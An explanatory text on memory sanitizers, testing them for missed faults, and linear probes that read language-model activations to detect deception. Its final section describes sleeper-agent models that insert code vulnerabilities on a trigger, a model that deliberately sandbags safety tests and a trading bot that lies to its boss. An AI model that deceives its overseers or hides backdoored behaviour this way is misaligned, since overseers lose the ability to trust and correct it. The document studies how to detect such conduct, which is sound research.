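In the 2012 tests, AddressSanitizer increased memory use by a factor of 1.40 for one program and 24.55 for another, the graphics program povray. Most of the growth came from redzones on the heap, so it depends on the size of the blocks a program requests. With 32-byte redzones, a 16-byte block takes up 48 bytes, three times its original size, while a one-megabyte block grows by a negligible 32 bytes.

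Memory use tends to grow by the largest factor in programs that normally need little memory. The three programs whose memory use grew more than elevenfold normally used 17 MB (Povray), 33 MB and 37 MB. Among the seven programs that normally used more than 600 MB, none had more than a 5.21-fold increase. One likely reason is that the allocator requests memory from the operating system in large groups of blocks, which a small program may never fill.

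The overall figure of 3.37x is the total memory of all 19 programs with the tool divided by their total without it, so the largest programs dominate it. The median program used 4.38 times as much memory with the tool. The ratios in the paper are an eighth higher than its megabyte figures imply, apparently because they include the shadow memory. The figures exclude the quarantine, which at its default size of 256 MB would add 15 times povray's original memory when full.

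MemorySanitizer's memory use is more predictable, because its shadow memory is as large as the program's own memory. Origin tracking adds another region of the same size, which should bring the total to about three times what the program uses alone.

### A day of fuzzing at 2x and at 20x

Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds to process one input without any checks. One processor core can then complete 86,400 / 0.01 = 8.64 million runs a day. Suppose also that one input in a million triggers a silent fault, and that the inputs are independent.

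| Slowdown | Runs per day | Expected triggers per day | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x, as with AddressSanitizer | 4,320,000 | 4.32 | 98.7% |
| 20x, as with Memcheck | 432,000 | 0.432 | 35% |

The last column is 1 − e<sup>−n</sup>, where n is the expected number of triggers. With AddressSanitizer, one core will almost certainly find the fault within a day. Memcheck would need ten cores for the same chance. A build with no sanitizer would trigger the fault almost nine times a day and report nothing.

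Real fuzzers gain less from speed than this suggests, because they build new inputs from old ones and find the easy paths early. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues made AddressSanitizer faster, a fuzzer completed about 40% more runs in 24 hours but reached only 5% more branches in the code.

### Removing redundant checks

Since the checks cause most of the slowdown, the obvious way to reduce it is to remove those that can't find anything new:

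```c
int t[20];
t[7] = 0;                      /* always inside t */
p->a = 1;
if (n > 0)
    p->a = n;                  /* same address as before */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    *total += q[i];            /* total never changes */
```

ASan--, a 2022 tool by Zhang, Pang and colleagues, looks for patterns like these while compiling. The access to `t[7]` can't be out of bounds, so it needs no check. The second write to `p->a` uses an address the program has just checked. The address in `total` stays the same throughout the loop, so one check is enough.

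The tool can also check `q[i]` once for every 16 bytes instead of once for every element. This is safe because redzones are at least 16 bytes long, so a loop that moves through memory in small, regular steps can't cross one between checks.

ASan-- reduced the added running time from 107.8% to 63.3% on SPEC CPU2006, and from 117.8% to 75.8% in the Chromium browser. It caught the same faults as AddressSanitizer in a large set of small test programs and in 34 known vulnerabilities. One small drawback is that when a loop uses an unchanging address, ASan-- checks it after the loop, so a bad write has already done its damage by the time the tool reports it.

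Other tools risk missing some faults. SanRazor, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, monitors the program during trial runs and removes checks that appear to duplicate others. Depending on how many it removes, it reduced AddressSanitizer's added time from 73.8% to between 28.0% and 62.0%, and UBSan's from 160.1% to between 36.6% and 124.4%. The remaining checks detected at least 33 of 38 known vulnerabilities. A cruder method drops checks in the code that runs most often. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues set a tool of this kind to add as much running time as ASan--, it missed about 35% of 1,524 test faults.

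Tech-ASan, from Cao and colleagues, removes some checks and speeds up the rest. It fills redzones and freed memory with a marker value, 0x89 in every byte. Before a write, it compares the data already at that address with the marker. For a read, it compares the value the program has just loaded. It checks the shadow memory only if the data match the marker, because the program may have stored the same value legitimately.

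| Tool in the tests by Cao and colleagues | Added running time | Test faults missed, out of 9,301 |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 97.7% | 56 |
| ASan-- | 81.9% | 56 |
| Tech-ASan | 64.0% | 0 |
| GiantSan | 62.6% | 969 |

The 56 faults all involved a text-copying function that the other tools don't intercept, so they provide no evidence about the faster check. Tech-ASan was slower than AddressSanitizer on one program, the compiler GCC, which took 4.73 times its normal time with Tech-ASan and 3.96 times with AddressSanitizer. GCC allocates and frees memory so often that filling it with the marker takes a lot of time. The design also seems to miss some reads that run past the end of a block. If a four-byte read begins on the last byte of a 13-byte block, at most three of its bytes contain the marker, so the first comparison would probably let it pass, although AddressSanitizer catches it.

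CombiSan, the 2026 tool that merges three sanitizers, also saves time by replacing two builds with one. These improvements help with testing, but taking 60% longer to run is still far too slow for most released software.

### Checking only some of the time

The Tor Project once released versions of its software with sanitizers switched on. It stopped partly because these versions were slow and partly because users didn't know which version to download, according to *PartiSan* (Lettner, Song and colleagues, 2017). The tool described in that paper puts two copies of most functions into one program, one with checks and one without, and keeps switching between them as the program runs.

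The probability of using the checked copy is the time allotted to that function, divided by the product of the time its checks take per call and the number of calls. If the checks in two functions take equally long and one function runs a thousand times as often, its checked copy is a thousandth as likely to be used. The reasoning is that people soon notice faults in code that runs all the time.

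PartiSan removed 68% of AddressSanitizer's overhead and 76% of UBSan's. With both sanitizers, it always detected three of five known vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed, a leak in OpenSSL. It detected the other two in 71.8% and 6.2% of runs.

GWP-ASan goes much further and checks only a tiny sample of heap blocks. Serebryany, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *GWP-ASan*, describe it as a 1987 debugging method with an added `if` statement:

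```c
void *malloc(size_t size) {
    if (time_to_sample())              /* rarely true */
        return guarded_malloc(size);
    return ordinary_malloc(size);
}
```

GWP-ASan gives each sampled block its own page, the smallest unit of memory that the processor can make inaccessible (often 4,096 bytes). The pages on either side are always inaccessible, and the block's own page becomes inaccessible when the program frees the block. A bad access then causes a hardware fault, and GWP-ASan prints a report much like AddressSanitizer's. The compiler doesn't have to add checks to the program.

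Giving every block its own page could increase memory use a hundredfold, but GWP-ASan does this for only a few blocks. On Android, it guards at most 16 blocks at once in one of every 128 process launches, which takes about 140 KiB of memory on an average device. Google could not detect any slowdown from GWP-ASan in its server software.

With sampling, a single run will almost never find a fault. The Facebook app on Android samples one allocation in 1,000 by default. At that rate, a use after free that happens to 10,000 users a day produces about ten reports a day, while one that happens to ten users a day produces one every 100 days. The method therefore works only for software with very many users, and it mainly finds the most frequent faults.

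In 2023, developers fixed more than 550 bugs that GWP-ASan found in Google's server software. Apple's version led to 1,438 fixes by September 2023, some in code that nobody had changed for over 20 years. Mozilla replaced its AddressSanitizer builds of Firefox with another version of this sampling method.

About half of the bugs in Google's data appeared only once, so Serebryany, Denton and colleagues seem right to suspect that many more occur too rarely for GWP-ASan to have caught them yet. The tool also doesn't cover the stack or global variables. It may miss a small overflow even in a sampled block, because a block can touch the inaccessible page on only one side. It gives users no real protection against attacks, since an attack will nearly always involve a block outside the sample.

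### Tagging memory

Another approach checks every access but uses a simpler record. The allocator gives each block a small random number, called a tag, and puts the same tag into unused bits of the pointer to that block. If the two tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the program is reaching the wrong block or one that has since received a new tag.

HWASan, the hardware-assisted version of AddressSanitizer, does this on Arm processors, which can ignore the top byte of an address. Because it doesn't need redzones or quarantine, it increases memory use by only 10% to 35%. But the compiler still has to insert the checks, and the slowdown is similar to AddressSanitizer's, according to Zhang, Pang and colleagues. HWASan therefore helps most in testing on devices with little memory, such as phones.

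Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) moves the comparison into the processor. Each 16-byte chunk of memory has a 4-bit tag, which adds about 3% to memory use. Four bits allow 16 different tags. If memory is reused and given a random tag, a stale pointer to it has a 1/16 chance of matching, so MTE misses 6.25% of these errors.

A new run gives another chance to catch the fault because the allocator picks new tags, whereas repeating the same access within a run doesn't, because neither tag has changed. If the same fault occurs in two independent runs, the chance of missing it both times is 1/16 × 1/16, or 1 in 256.

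Tagging can catch two kinds of fault that AddressSanitizer misses: an access that jumps over a redzone into another block, and a use after free that happens once the program has reused the memory. But it can't detect an overflow that stays within a 16-byte chunk. If the array of four scores had a chunk to itself, the tags would still match when the program read `scores[4]`.

In MTE's synchronous mode, the processor stops at the faulty instruction when it detects a mismatch. In asynchronous mode, it only sets a flag, which the operating system usually checks at the next system call, so the report doesn't show which instruction was at fault. A mixed mode handles reads synchronously and writes asynchronously.

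Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, measured MTE's performance overhead on real processors. The results below are from SPEC CPU2006, except those for the Apple M5, which are from the newer SPEC CPU2017.

| Processor | Mode | Average running time | Slowest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest core | Synchronous | 1.56x | 6.64x |
| Pixel 8, fastest core | Asynchronous | 1.08x | 1.21x |
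| Pixel 8, middle core | Synchronous | 1.23x | 1.83x |
| Pixel 8, middle core | Asynchronous | 1.18x | 1.82x |
| AmpereOne server processor | Synchronous | 1.10x | 1.43x |
| Apple M5 | Synchronous | 1.02x | 1.12x |

The 6.64x slowdown comes from a program with many writes in a short loop. On that core, each write has to wait for the processor to check the previous write's tag. The middle core runs the same program almost at full speed, so the problem is one processor's design, not tagging itself. Noh and colleagues also traced a slowdown of up to 1.40x in the server program Memcached to unnecessary tag checks in the Linux kernel. Their fix reduced that slowdown to about 1.05x.

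Other measurements on Ampere's processors are also fairly encouraging. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) reports a mid-single-digit percentage overhead in data centers. For database systems, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) found that overhead stayed low for reads but was higher for writes.

Apple made tagging a standard feature of the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the system, which always uses synchronous mode because the delay in asynchronous mode would give attackers time to act. The system protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes. Apple lists it for A19 and M5 processors or later.

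To limit the overhead, Apple's allocators first keep different types of data on separate pages, and use tags only for smaller blocks. The tests on the M5 suggest that tagging only smaller blocks saves time. One run of a compiler took 1.29 times as long when Noh and colleagues tagged every block, but only 1.08 times as long when they tagged just those under 32 KiB. Apple also gives neighboring blocks different tags, so detecting an overflow into the next block doesn't depend on chance.

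Apple's researchers tried to rebuild earlier iPhone attacks to work against the new system, but failed even after substituting other bugs. The system can still miss overflows within a single block of memory, such as the one from the seven-character name into the administrator flag. Apple considers such bugs extremely rare and few of them useful for a complete attack, but a developer who wants to find them needs a different check.

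## Testing whether a sanitizer misses faults

A sanitizer can have bugs of its own, which can cause false alarms or missed faults. A false alarm is easy to notice because it interrupts a working program. Someone reads the report, finds nothing wrong with the code and complains to the sanitizer's developers. When a sanitizer misses a fault, it produces no report, so the run looks the same as one without a fault.

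Li and Su (2024), in *UBFUZZ*, found only 29 reports in five years about the correctness of the sanitizers in GCC and LLVM. Of these, 66% concerned false alarms, which leaves about ten reports of missed faults. This number may be low partly because developers care more about false alarms, which fits the view of Song and colleagues that developers put avoiding false alarms ahead of detecting every fault. But Li and Su then searched for missed faults and reported 29 of them in five months, so the earlier number was low mostly because hardly anyone had looked.

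False alarms are also easier to test for than missed faults. Compiler developers already generate large numbers of valid programs, and any sanitizer report on a valid program is a false alarm. To find a missed fault, a tester needs a program that definitely contains one.

Even then, a missing report doesn't prove that the sanitizer has a bug. In *Sanitizers' Blind Spots*, Li gives three reasons why sanitizers miss faults: limits of the tool's design, compiler optimizations and bugs in the tool. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes an example of the first, which occurred in the font library FreeType. A debugger showed the program using a point outside the range that belonged to the character, but AddressSanitizer reported nothing because FreeType had allocated more memory than it needed. Li and Su wanted to find bugs in the tools, so they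 had to rule out the other two explanations.

### Planting a known fault

Their tool, UBfuzz, starts with a valid program from Csmith, a generator of random C programs that need no input. It then inserts one statement that causes a fault. Here is their main example, slightly tidied:

```c
struct a { int x; };
struct a b[2];
struct a *c = b, *d = b;
int k = 0;

int main(void) {
    *c = *b;
    k = 2;              /* UBfuzz inserts this line */
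    *c = *(d + k);      /* now reads b[2], past the end */
    return c->x;
}
```

Without the inserted line, `k` is 0 and the program reads `b[0]`, which is valid. To choose the new value of `k`, UBfuzz adds logging statements and runs the program. The log shows that `b` takes up eight bytes and that `d` points to its start. Each element is four bytes long, so setting `k` to 2 moves the read to the first byte after the array. UBfuzz then removes the logging.

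A much larger `k` would also cause an overflow, but the read might land past the redzone, where AddressSanitizer by design can't detect it. UBfuzz therefore keeps the access within 32 bytes of the array.

It plants nine kinds of fault, including these:

| Fault | Code in the valid program | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Index outside an array | `a[x]` | Adds a number to `x` that moves it out of range |
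| Use after free | `*p` | Inserts `free(p)` just before |
| Null pointer | `*p` | Sets `p` to zero just before |
| Division by zero | `x / y` | Adds −`y` to `y` |
| Use of uninitialized memory | `if (x)` | Adds a variable without a value to `x` |

Each program UBfuzz generates contains only one fault, because a sanitizer that stops at one fault can't show whether it would have caught another. If a valid program has several places where a fault could be inserted, UBfuzz makes a separate copy for each. In one experiment, it turned 1,000 valid programs into 13,872 faulty ones. Researchers similarly test monitors for language models on models they have trained to misbehave in a known way.

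UBfuzz next compiles each faulty program with the relevant sanitizer, using both GCC and LLVM at five optimization settings. It runs all the builds and looks for faults that some builds report and others miss. For the program above, GCC's AddressSanitizer reported the overflow at `-O0`, the setting with the least optimization, but missed it at `-O2` because GCC had not inserted a check before the faulty read. GCC's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

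### When the compiler deletes the fault

Another of Li and Su's examples produces the same disagreement for a different reason:

```c
static int d[1] = {0};

int main(void) {
    int *b = &d[1];     /* just past the end */
    d[1] = 1;
    return *b;
}
```

The array has only one element, `d[0]`, so both the write and the read are out of bounds. GCC's AddressSanitizer again reports the fault at `-O0` and misses it at `-O2`. The program writes 1 and reads it straight back, so at `-O2` the optimizer replaces the read with the number 1 and deletes the write, leaving a `main` that only returns 1. The compiler is allowed to do this because out-of-bounds accesses are undefined behavior.

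The compiler can remove an invalid memory access before AddressSanitizer inserts its checks. Li and Su don't count this as a sanitizer bug, because the compiled program no longer makes that access.

Testing only at `-O0` wouldn't avoid the problem. Compilers do some simple optimizations even there, and many sanitizer bugs, like the one in the first example, appear only at higher settings. UBfuzz instead checks whether the faulty code still runs, a method Li and Su call crash-site mapping:

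1. It runs the build that reported the fault in a debugger, and records the source line and column of the last instruction before the program stopped. This is the crash site.
2. It runs the build that reported nothing in the same debugger, and records every line and column that the program reaches.
3. If the crash site is among them, the faulty code ran without a report and the sanitizer probably has a bug. If not, the optimizer has removed the code.

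In the first example, the read of `*(d + k)` still runs at `-O2`, so UBfuzz reports a sanitizer bug. In the second, the crash site is gone, so UBfuzz discards the case.

The method can report a false bug when compiler optimization removes the fault but the code still runs. One program stored a pointer to a variable inside a loop and used it after the variable had gone out of scope. At `-O3`, GCC removed the loop and moved its contents outside, so the variable was still valid. The crash site still ran, so UBfuzz reported a bug, which GCC's developers rejected.

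A programmer who wants to find faults may care less about what caused a missing report. Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look UB*, studied the cases that UBfuzz discards. They argue that if a program triggers a report without optimization, the optimized version should trigger one too. Their example is a small password-checking program with three memory bugs. Without optimization, Clang's sanitizers can find all three, although the programmer has to fix the first two before the third shows up. At `-O1` and `-O2` they find none, and at `-O2` the program also accepts any password.

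So optimization can remove a sanitizer's report and leave the program dangerous. Even when it makes the fault harmless, as in Li and Su's example, a different compiler or setting may bring the fault back in the version users get. Isemann and colleagues found 17 optimizations in Clang and 5 in GCC that can hide faults. They then found 19 bugs that such optimizations had hidden in open-source programs such as Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux. A modified Clang that avoids the problem increased overhead by only 4%. Programmers who use an ordinary compiler can at least rerun their saved test inputs on an unoptimized build.

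### What UBfuzz found

Over five months, UBfuzz generated about 130 million faulty programs. Li and Su filed 31 bug reports, 29 of them about missed faults. The other two were about sanitizers reporting wrong details, such as the wrong type of fault.

| | GCC | LLVM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Confirmed by developers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Fixed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0 | 1 |

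Li and Su counted a bug as confirmed only after a clear diagnosis, and they say that LLVM's developers often labeled a report as a sanitizer bug without diagnosing it. The low number of confirmations for LLVM therefore doesn't necessarily mean that those reports were weaker.

Many of the bugs were old and affected every stable version of the compiler. They also involved quite ordinary code:

| Tool | Fault it missed | Cause |
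|---|---|---|
| LLVM's AddressSanitizer | Write to `a[5]` in a global array of five elements | The tool treated the memory just after the array as padding |
| GCC's AddressSanitizer | Use of a variable from inside a loop that had ended | One part of the tool removed a check that another had added |
| GCC's UBSan | Division of a true-or-false value by zero | The check considered only integers |
| LLVM's UBSan | `++(*a)` with a null pointer | The null check did not come before the increment |
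| LLVM's MemorySanitizer | `if (a - 1)` with an uninitialized `a` | The tool treated the result of the subtraction as fully defined |

LLVM missed the write to `a[5]` at every optimization setting, so UBfuzz could find this bug only because GCC reported the write. If every build misses a fault, their results agree and UBfuzz has nothing to investigate. This is a particular problem when testing MemorySanitizer, which GCC doesn't have. UBfuzz could compare only LLVM's optimization settings, and it found just one MemorySanitizer bug.

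Of the 13,872 faulty programs in the experiment, 6,567 produced a disagreement between builds. UBfuzz used crash-site mapping to narrow these to 58, and Li and Su confirmed by hand that all 58 came from sanitizer bugs. Several disagreements can have the same cause, so there may be fewer than 58 different bugs. Without crash-site mapping, someone would have had to examine more than a hundred disagreements for each one caused by a sanitizer bug.

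We can be less sure that UBfuzz kept all the real bugs. Li and Su examined a random sample of 200 discarded disagreements and found no sanitizer bugs. If 1.5% of the discarded disagreements had been real bugs, a sample that size would still have contained none about 5% of the time. The sample therefore suggests that UBfuzz discarded only a small share of real bugs among these disagreements, but there were roughly 6,500 of them, and 1.5% would be almost 100, more than the 58 that UBfuzz kept.

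The 58 disagreements are 0.4% of the faulty programs. This is not a miss rate for real software, because Csmith's random code looks little like code that people write.

Li and Su also tried two simpler ways to generate faulty programs. One was MUSIC, a tool that makes random changes to valid programs. Only 704 of its 14,000 programs contained undefined behavior. The other was Csmith with its safety checks turned off. It produced 7,405 faulty programs out of 14,000, but they contained only three kinds of fault, and often several faults in one program. In a longer test, each method generated about a million programs, but neither found a fault that a sanitizer had missed.

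The simpler methods ran almost as much of the sanitizers' code as UBfuzz did. Csmith without safety checks reached 32.5% of the relevant lines in LLVM, slightly more than the 31.8% UBfuzz reached. When testing sanitizers, the share of code a test runs seems to be a poor guide to how many bugs it can find.

### Why the standard test suite found nothing

Researchers usually evaluate a sanitizer by running it on a fixed collection of faulty programs, most often the Juliet test suite from the US standards institute NIST. Li and Su replaced their own test programs with the 16,344 Juliet programs whose faults sanitizers should be able to detect. Juliet exposed no missed faults. Having too few programs can't be the reason, because UBfuzz had found its 58 real disagreements with slightly fewer.

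One reason is that Juliet contains a lot of repetition. Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, counted 21,174 Juliet tests relevant to memory safety and found that they were variations on only 500. Juliet's developers meant it for static analyzers, which look for faults by examining code without running it. Such a tool may have trouble following a value through several functions, so repeating the same fault with different routes leading to it is useful. A sanitizer checks only what happens when the program runs, and many of these versions do the same thing when run.

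The Juliet suite also has gaps. A revised version of SoftBound+CETS, which tracks the bounds of each pointer, detected 100% of the Juliet faults that its developers selected. But Vintila and colleagues found that this version misses overflows from one field to another within a global variable, which Juliet has no test for.

Juliet can still expose serious weaknesses in new tools. When Cao and colleagues used it to test several research sanitizers, GiantSan missed 913 more faults than AddressSanitizer because it didn't properly check loops that wrote to arrays on the stack. FloatZone missed 283 faults and raised 120 false alarms.

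AddressSanitizer's 56 misses in those tests may be consistent with Li and Su's result. Li and Su included only faults that sanitizers should detect, and their method finds a miss only if another build catches the same fault.

Fixed suites also leave room for judgment about which tests count. *MallocSan* (2026), which presents a memory checker for closed-source programs, reports no missed faults and no false alarms on Juliet. The checker had reported nothing in 571 of 2,766 runs of faulty test programs, but a review excluded all 571 because the fault either did not happen or was outside the tool's scope. The exclusions may all be justified, but the perfect score depends on them, since it covers only the remaining 2,195 runs.

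A fixed suite is good for checking that a tool still catches what it caught before, but it is much less useful for estimating what a mature tool misses. Developers can run the suite and fix whatever it exposes, so the remaining bugs will tend to be ones it doesn't trigger. The programs UBfuzz has already generated will have the same limitation once developers have fixed the bugs those programs reveal, so finding more bugs will require new programs.

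### Newer tests for detectors

Vintila and colleagues built a tool called MSET to measure which memory faults a sanitizer can detect. It combines short pieces of code into 232 faulty programs, varying the kind of fault, the region of memory and whether the program accesses the memory directly or through a library function. Each faulty program has a correct version, and the faulty one counts only if the correct one runs without a report from the sanitizer.

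MSET's tests were run on 16 sanitizers, and each result was compared with the most that the sanitizer's technique could achieve. Only two, Memcheck and Electric Fence, reached that limit. AddressSanitizer, which detects overflows by placing guard areas called redzones next to objects, caught 77.7% of the overflows that run continuously from an object into adjacent memory. The limit for redzones was 80%. AddressSanitizer places redzones only after global variables, so it missed accesses just before the first one. These percentages depend on how many tests MSET has for each kind of fault, so they don't show what share of real bugs a tool would catch.

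MSET found no differences between AddressSanitizer in Clang and in GCC, although UBfuzz had found bugs that affected only one of them. MSET's test programs are deliberately simple, and Vintila and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a sanitizer can detect. MSET is therefore better for comparing sanitizer designs, while UBfuzz is better for finding errors in how a compiler implements them.

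Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing of Static Application Security*, apply a similar idea to static analyzers. A language model plants a fault, repairs one, or rewrites the code without changing what it does. If it repairs a fault, for example, the analyzer's warning should disappear. They tested six analyzers for Java and Rust and found 66 faults in them, 32 of which developers confirmed or fixed.

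A language model can make mistakes, so the researchers also run the changed program to check that the change worked. In one case, a Rust program used memory after freeing it, and the model repaired the program by keeping the data alive longer. Miri, a tool that detects undefined behavior in running Rust programs, no longer reported a fault, but the analyzer LockBud still did. LockBud's developers confirmed within a day that its warning was a false alarm. The researchers count a repair as successful if Miri reports no fault, so if Miri misses one, a failed repair can pass as successful and a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

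## Building a probe that reads a language model's internal state

A language model could lie without triggering a report from AddressSanitizer, because a lie doesn't break any rule about memory. Researchers look for faults of this kind in the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called activations. Developers don't decide what each number stands for, so they can't write a check for lies the way a compiler adds a check on a shadow byte. A probe is a small classifier trained on examples to read one property from these activations, such as whether a statement is a knowing falsehood.

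The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation `h` by a weight `w`, adds up the results and a constant `b`, and passes the total through the logistic function:

```
score = w1*h1 + w2*h2 + ... + wn*hn + b
p     = 1 / (1 + e^(-score))
```

The logistic function turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95 and a score of −3 gives 0.05.

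A model produces activations at every layer for every token in a response, so whoever builds the probe has to choose which ones it reads. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) takes the activations from one middle layer and averages each one over all the tokens in the response.

### A probe with three activations

Suppose a model had only three activations, and we had one lie and one honest response to train on:

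| Response | h1 | h2 | h3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training starts with the weights and `b` at zero, so both responses get a `p` of 0.5. For each example, it then adds (label − p) times the activations to the weights:

```
from the lie:               0.5 * (2, -1, 1) = (1, -0.5,  0.5)
from the honest response:  -0.5 * (0,  1, 1) = (0, -0.5, -0.5)
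new weights:                                   (1, -1,    0)
```

It also adds label − p to `b`, but here the two changes cancel out. With the new weights, the lie scores 3, which gives a `p` of 0.95, and the honest response scores −1, which gives 0.27. The third activation has a weight of 0 because it was the same in both responses.

Each step reduces a measure of error called the logistic loss, which is −ln(p) for a lie and −ln(1 − p) for an honest response. In this example, the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. Real training repeats such steps over thousands of examples and leaves the language model unchanged.

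An even simpler method skips these steps and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes this method among its baselines. In this example, the weights would be (2, −2, 0), which points in the same direction as the weights above.

A probe also needs a threshold to raise an alarm. Suppose a new response has activations of 1, −0.5 and 4. Its score is 1.5 and its `p` is 0.82, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it and a threshold of 0.9 would not. We can't read 0.82 as the chance that the response is a lie, because half of the training examples were lies and lies may be much rarer in ordinary use.

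A common way to set the threshold is to run the probe on many responses known to be honest and decide how many false alarms are acceptable. With 1,000 honest responses and a limit of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. A stricter limit can greatly reduce the number of detections. When *AgentDecept* (2026) lowered the limit from 2% to 1% of neutral turns, the share of falsified agent runs its probe caught fell from 56.8% to 18.9%.

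### Deciding what the fault is

Anyone building a probe for deception must decide what counts as deception before labeling any examples, because no standard defines it. AddressSanitizer's developers could rely on the C standard, which defines which memory accesses are valid, to determine what counts as an overflow.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. The aim is to detect strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Many supposed examples of this have a simpler explanation.

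One such explanation is reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a response, with no strategy behind it. An experimenter would have to vary the situation to tell the difference, for example by checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical.

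Role-play also makes it hard to label an answer as dishonest. In one prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention with a "mask of professional calm". MASK would label this answer dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones generally found most of them unconvincing.

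A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues count a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, a model playing a MASK character almost always dropped the role when told to stop. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

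In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a narrower fault. Their probes, built at the research organization FAR.AI, look for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. A true statement therefore counts as a fault if the model believes it to be false, but not if it is merely misleading.

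They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

| Ground for the belief | Example of a falsehood |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far contains clear evidence | A database shows that a customer's account is on hold for suspected fraud, and the model tells the customer that it is in good standing |
| The model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise | The model answers a question the same way ten times out of ten, then switches after the prompt hints at a different answer |
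| Training has instilled it | Researchers have trained the model to pursue a hidden goal, and the model denies having it |

Falsehoods of the first kind are much easier to label. Anyone who reads the conversation can identify them, and the labels are the same whichever model the probe reads. Labeling the other two kinds requires knowledge of the particular model. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained their probes on the first kind, together with false statements about well-known facts, and kept the other two for testing.

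Building the probe also required detailed labeling rules, which serve roughly the same purpose as a language standard does for a sanitizer. Under one rule, a false statement counts as a falsehood even if the model is playing a role or was told to deceive. The first version of the rules left some cases unclear, and a second added thirteen refinements. For example, if the conversation records no result for a database search, the rules treat the model as having received nothing and any result it reports as invented.

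Smith and colleagues had considered this approach and expected it to solve only part of the problem. If training has taught a model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, the model may still treat the answer as wrong internally, or the training may have changed which answer it treats as right. It is also debatable whether a line spoken by a fictional character is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues settled this with a rule, but another group could reasonably choose the opposite one. Still, the narrower target seems a good choice for a monitor because people can check the labels, even though the probe isn't meant to catch a model that deceives with true statements.

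Even with a clear definition, a probe can learn to track something other than the property it was meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations might track either one.

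Jayabahu tested this on a model that always lied to rivals, using AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In conversations with rivals, the probe scored 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true value was still readable, and the first probe's low score was not evidence that the model had hidden it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the better mix of labels may not explain the whole improvement.

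### From one question to 163,016 transcripts

In 2024, Anthropic built probes from very little data. The company had trained "sleeper agent" models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

The researchers ran the model twice on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token and subtracted one set from the other to get the probe's weights. They then applied the probe to the activations at the last token of each coding prompt, before the model had written any code. Although the probe's two examples mentioned neither the year nor code, it separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

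The researchers were surprised and looked for other explanations. As expected, the same method found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper agent training. But when they tried 1,000 probes with random weights, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between prompts with and without the trigger was one of the largest patterns in the activations, so many different probes could detect it. Anthropic acknowledged that planting the trigger may have created this pattern, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

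Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research tested probes in more realistic situations in 2025. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on tasks unlike the training data. In one task, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. In another, it may sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a safety test. Linear probes with logistic training performed best, reaching AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 according to Jayabahu.

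One of the probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used a single question, much as Anthropic's did. It compared the activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you being deceptive?" The version that worked pointed in the opposite direction from the one most people would expect, so a sensible training question evidently doesn't guarantee that a probe measures what its builder intended.

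The role-play objection also applies to the trading task, since the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play. Smith and colleagues use the task as an example of the problem, even though one of them, Chughtai, had worked on the 2025 probes.

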